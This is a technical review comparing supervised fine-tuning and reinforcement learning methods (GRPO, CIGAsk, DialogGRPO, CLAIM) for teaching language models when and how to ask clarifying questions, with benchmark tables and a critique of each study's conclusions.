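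None of these tests covers the last row of the table of situations, where the assistant should answer without a tool. The benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) comes closer to covering it. Without a tool, models can solve most of its easy tasks but almost none of its hard ones, so a developer can count needless calls on the easy tasks and missing calls on the hard ones.

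## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer can also teach a model when to ask without preference pairs, either through SFT on conversations in which the assistant asked at the right moments or through reinforcement learning.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves unsolved

With SFT alone on PACIFIC, Su and Healey's two models learned to ask about most of the ambiguous requests but rarely reached the right answer afterwards. The last two rows below are hypothetical and assume that any extra questions would succeed as often as the existing ones.

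| Ambiguous requests | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | 68% | 71% |
| Right answer, once it has asked | 28% | 18% |
| Asks and then answers correctly | 19% | 13% |
| The same, if it always asked | 28% | 18% |
| The same, if it always answered correctly after asking | 68% | 71% |

Choosing the right action every time would help another 9% and 5% of users with ambiguous requests, while perfect execution would help another 49% and 58%. A method judged mainly on action choice can therefore seem to need little improvement even though most of these users still get a wrong answer.

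A model can even score well on choosing actions and still give fewer right answers, because asking a question helps only if it leads to the right answer more often than a guess would. A model that succeeds after 18% of its questions might do better by guessing between two years. Su and Healey's figures don't show whether it would, because their scoring treats a correct guess on an ambiguous request as a failure.

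Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. This goes further than their evidence, because the failures also include cases where the model asked the wrong question. Giving the model the recorded question and reply, and testing only its final answer, would separate the two kinds of failure. More SFT data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Extra turns written by GPT-4o brought modest gains that soon levelled off, and adding written-out reasoning sometimes made the results worse.

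Khebour and Krishnaswamy found the same order of learning in their shopping task. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on three amounts of data to imitate ideal play.

| Training episodes | F1 for deciding to ask | Right object when two or more questions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.973 | 33% |
| 11,035 | 1.000 | 71% |
| 29,635, most of them synthetic | 1.000 | 88% |

Deciding whether to ask a question is unusually easy here, because the assistant sees a list of candidates, which contains only one when the request is clear. But learning to choose useful questions and when to stop asking took far more data.

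### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the recent reinforcement learning work on clarification uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, or plays out several whole conversations, and each one receives a reward r. The *advantage* of response i compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = ( r_i − average of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

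Reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the others. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes small.

When a GRPO group has two responses with different rewards, their advantages are always +1 and −1, so the group works much like a preference pair. The main difference from DPO on a fixed dataset is that GRPO samples responses from the current model, so it doesn't spend updates on a losing response that the model would never write. GRPO can also compare a guess, a question and a refusal in one group.

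GRPO can't reinforce a question that the model never samples. If a model asks a question 1% of the time, only 5% of groups of five responses will contain one. If it asks 20% of the time, two thirds will. Developers therefore usually run SFT before GRPO. In DPO, a different-action pair always contains a question because the developer supplied it.

GRPO can have the same problem with ambiguous requests as DPO. Suppose 60% of users who ask about the receivables mean leases and 40% mean loans, the good question always leads to the right answer, and each question lowers the reward by 0.1. Each group contains two guesses of 3,419 and two good questions, all for the same simulated user.

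| User meant | Reward for the guess | Reward for the question | Question's advantage | Question's advantage without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Loans (40%) | 0 | 0.9 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.15 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a loss of 0.1 the same weight as a gain of 0.9, so training follows the majority, as it does with preference labels. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this. Removing the penalty for asking a question also avoids it, because the rewards within each lease user's group are then equal and produce no update.

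### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues designed CIGAsk to teach a model both when to ask and what to ask. At each step the model can think, ask or answer, with at most three questions per request. GPT-4o plays a user who knows what the request meant. The reward has three parts:

- the overlap in words between the final answer and the recorded one, measured by F1
- 0.3 times the *information gain* of each question
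- a bonus or penalty of 0.3 for the choice of action

The information gain measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model to predict the recorded answer y*:

gain = log P_ref( y* | conversation with the reply ) − log P_ref( y* | conversation without the reply )

If the reply raises the probability of the right figure from 0.05 to 0.25, the gain is log 5 ≈ 1.61 and the question's reward is 0.48. The simulated user has instructions to push back on vague questions, so "Could you give me more details?" should receive almost no reward. This reward applies only to the question, while the other two rewards apply to the whole conversation.

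CIGAsk's bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it directly. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering. The label provides the same information that action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) takes from the recorded action to decide which response to prefer. CIGAsk needs no preference pairs, but it still needs labels for the choice of action.

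Li and colleagues removed the two extra rewards separately and together, using Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC.

| Reward | Final-answer F1 | F1 when it asked | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

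Rewarding only the final answer did little to teach the model to ask questions, perhaps because it started from an SFT model that never asked any, so few groups would have contained a good one. Most of the improvement in asking came from the bonus, and therefore from the labels.

The full method also asks clarifying questions too often. Only 16% of these requests are ambiguous, and it asks a question on 26% of the clear ones, so about 60% of its questions are unnecessary. The F1 column for requests where it asked includes those clear requests, so it is a poor measure of how well the model uses a clarification. Those F1 scores don't show that CIGAsk has solved the problem that Su and Healey found.

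Li and colleagues argue that SFT alone does not teach a model when to ask for clarification, because their SFT model asked for it on none of the ambiguous requests. Su and Healey's SFT version of the same base model asked for clarification on 71% of them. Li and colleagues' SFT stage was short, with about 1,300 conversations and 84 training steps, while Su and Healey trained for eight passes over their data. Even so, a rate of zero is strange for a model that has just been trained on examples of clarification.

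SFT may even choose actions better than CIGAsk, as measured by macro F1. Su and Healey report that SFT raised macro F1 by about 40 points for Qwen, which would put it near 86, since a model that never asks scores about 46. The rates in the last row of the table imply a score of about 69 for CIGAsk. CIGAsk catches more of the ambiguous requests, but its unnecessary questions lower its score by more than those catches raise it.

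ACT is the only preference-trained baseline. To make the comparison fairer, Li and colleagues also trained CIGAsk on ACT's base model, Zephyr 7B. CIGAsk's final-answer F1 was 0.709, against 0.657 for ACT, and 0.686 against 0.620 when the model had asked a question. CIGAsk still had far more training data, which may explain the gap. Its macro F1 for choosing whether to ask works out at about 84 on Zephyr, below the 89.6 for ACT and the 86.9 for SFT with 250 conversations. On this evidence, reinforcement learning improved the answers, but training on preference pairs worked at least as well for learning whether to ask.

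All CIGAsk results come from single training runs, and results may vary a lot between runs. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, final-answer F1 fell to about 0.70, lower than with no bonus. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none, so differences of a few points in the table may be noise.

Two other changes had much larger effects. Measuring information gain with the model being trained, instead of the frozen copy, lowered final-answer F1 to 0.607. Replacing GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model lowered it to 0.677. Li and colleagues checked eight conversations by hand, and the small simulator's reply was consistent with the user's intent in only one. A 7-billion-parameter simulator gave consistent replies in all eight, and training with it produced nearly the same results as training with GPT-4o.

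### Gains over a fine-tuned starting point

Khebour and Krishnaswamy ran GRPO starting from their best SFT model. They also ran ArCHer, which trains the chooser and the writer together. Neither method improved on the SFT model.

| Training | Average reward over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.938 (one run) | – |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.926 | 0.025 |
| SFT, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 0.011 |
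| SFT, then BACE | 0.940 | less than 0.001 |

Part of the reason is that SFT left little room for improvement. It imitated an oracle that plays almost optimally for this reward, and no such oracle is available for real conversations. GRPO also made very few updates, between 38 and 66 in a pass over 11,035 episodes, presumably because most groups of four conversations ended with equal rewards.

One GRPO run got clearly worse during training. After about 8,000 episodes the model stopped asking a second question, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. GRPO gives every token in a conversation the same advantage, so it can't assign different credit to a useful first question and a wasted second one.

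Dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed. With two jackets left, a model that always picks the same one is right half the time. Asking a second question would have lowered its reward by 0.1 when its pick was right and raised it by 1.9 when its pick was wrong. After the division, the two cases can have equal and opposite effects on training, so the benefit of asking disappears. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not test this explanation.

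GRPO's results on the development set are harder to understand. Their average and spread are consistent with one of the five runs never asking for clarification, but in the main test every run asked about every ambiguous request.

BACE, which freezes the writer, was the only method to match SFT. Much of its advantage seems to come from tracking which objects are still possible. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy made the chooser treat every candidate as still possible, 220 of its 690 decisions changed. They report no GRPO run with the same tracking, so freezing the writer may matter less than it appears to in the main comparison.

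Reinforcement learning improved scores more when the SFT model was weaker. An SFT model trained without synthetic episodes scored 0.908 on its own and 0.945 when BACE chose between its questions and answers. But a full run of BACE takes about 18 hours of processor time, compared with 3.5 for GRPO.

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) instead used SFT to train one model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, and GRPO to train a second model to write it. The task is to answer questions about images when the answer depends on something outside the picture, such as the country the photo is from. The table shows how often the final answer was right on ClearVQA, a dataset not used for training.

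| Training | InternVL3 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| SFT for both models | 13.8% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| SFT for the choice, GRPO for the question | 21.3% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| The same, with a perfect choice | 30.5% | 35.8% | 41.8% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice is not the main bottleneck. This is true of the largest model, for which better questions added 18 points and a perfect choice would add 7. For the two smaller models, a perfect choice would add about as much as the better questions did. Even with a perfect choice, more than half of the answers would be wrong, so the problem after clarification also occurs outside PACIFIC.

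### Open-ended requests

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) replaces human labels with disagreement between models. Five language models answer the same request, and if their answers fall into groups with different meanings, the request probably needs clarifying. A separate model judges whether anything is missing, and another settles conflicts. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples built this way, using SFT and then GRPO.

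The comparison model, ClariLM, learned from about 120,000 examples, including preference data. The figures measure how often each model correctly judged whether a request needed clarification.

| Training | ClariLM's test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| SFT | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| ClariLM | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |

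Adding GRPO to SFT raised scores by two or three points, to about the same level as ClariLM. This suggests that a developer can do without preference data, but it provides little evidence about preference pairs themselves, because the two systems learned from different examples. IN3 has only 108 requests, so GRPO's gain there is two requests, and neither SFT nor GRPO beat a system that always asks. GRPO's reward in *CLAIM* measured agreement with the constructed labels rather than whether asking led to a better answer, so the model could learn little from it beyond what SFT had already covered.

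Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article's economic implications in five bullet points becomes "Help me work on this article". A simulated user reveals a missing detail only when the model asks about it. The test contains 250 requests, each in a complete version and two vague ones.

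The training method DialogGRPO is quite different from ordinary GRPO. Another model, GLM-5.1, writes several possible questions at each point in a conversation, and the replies to each are simulated in advance. A question scores well if it recovers missing details and if the conversations that continue from it end in good answers. The model being trained then learns to reproduce all the questions, with a weight of exp(A/β) on a question with advantage A. Every weight is positive, so this amounts to SFT with more weight on the better questions. As with ordinary DPO, the responses stay fixed during training.

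| Qwen3.5 27B | Asks if the goal is unclear | Asks if details are missing too | Asks if nothing is missing | Answer F1 if details are missing too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| SFT on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

The prompt made the model ask more questions whether or not information was missing. SFT taught it to distinguish the two cases and accounts for most of the gain over the untrained model. DialogGRPO added about six points to the rate of asking and 0.04 to answer F1. Without the part of the score based on the eventual final answer, its answer F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.60, which supports labelling questions by the final answers they lead to.

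The low rate of needless questions is more likely to come from the training conversations than from the comparison within groups, because SFT had nearly the same rate without any such comparison. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison, arguing that asking becomes less likely when every candidate question is poor. That explanation doesn't work, because advantages within a group average zero however poor the questions are.

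The tendency to ask for clarification transferred only partly to other kinds of ambiguity. On AmbigQA's ambiguous factual questions, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way asked 34.4% of the time.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

None of these papers trains DPO and GRPO on the same examples from the same starting model. Even the studies that share PACIFIC differ in ways that change the scores:

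| Study | Main base model | Training data | When the simulated user gives the missing detail | Measure of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Zephyr 7B | Up to 250 PACIFIC conversations | Gemini replies from a summary of what the user wants | Overlap in words and numbers |
| Su and Healey | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | PACIFIC | GPT-4o replies only if the question matches the recorded one | GPT-4o's verdict, right or wrong |
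| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Full PACIFIC training set | GPT-4o replies to any specific, relevant question | Overlap in words |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Qwen2.5 7B | Shopping episodes | A script always replies accurately | Right or wrong object |

Su and Healey would count a sensible question as a failure if it differed from the recorded one, while Li and colleagues could give it a full reward. An answer can also score well on overlap even when one wrong word makes it incorrect. Comparisons within a single paper that change only the training method are therefore much more informative than comparisons between papers.

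### Current models without special training

Zhang and colleagues also tested three frontier models on their vague requests without telling them to ask for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked for it on 1.6% of the requests with an unclear goal and 10.8% of those that also lacked details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%. All three now have successors, which may behave differently. The open models, which ranged from 8 to 120 billion parameters, asked on fewer than 4% of either kind, so size didn't obviously help.

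The same Gemini model asks far more questions in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, RegretBench, contains ambiguous factual questions such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", which could refer to several forts. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers, and GPT-5 Nano plays the user. The model scores 1 for identifying what the user meant, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions.

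Regret is how far this score falls below that of a reference planner, which is given the possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them. Ta and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the planner's score and that of the best immediate answer. The result is 0 if the model scores as well as the planner and 1 if it scores only as well as the best immediate answer.

| Model | Finds the intended meaning | Questions per request | Normalised regret |
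|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | almost none | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Most of these models ask and usually find the right meaning, but even the best gets less than half of the benefit the planner gets from asking. K2Think V2 succeeds about as often as DeepSeek but asks so many questions that it scores far worse than an immediate answer would.

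The two benchmarks probably disagree about Gemini because they present the task differently. The example prompts in RegretBench have the model mark each response as a question or an answer, which makes asking an explicit option. Ta and colleagues also kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible in the wording. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a vague request and let them respond as they normally would. Current models can evidently ask useful questions when given the option, but they seldom do so unprompted. RegretBench has no clear requests, so it can't show whether the same models would also ask when they shouldn't.

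Asking questions is less worthwhile when users give less helpful answers. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per request instead of 1.1, yet its success rate fell from 71% to 67% and its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 0.96. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate of 77% but needed 2.0 questions instead of 1.6.
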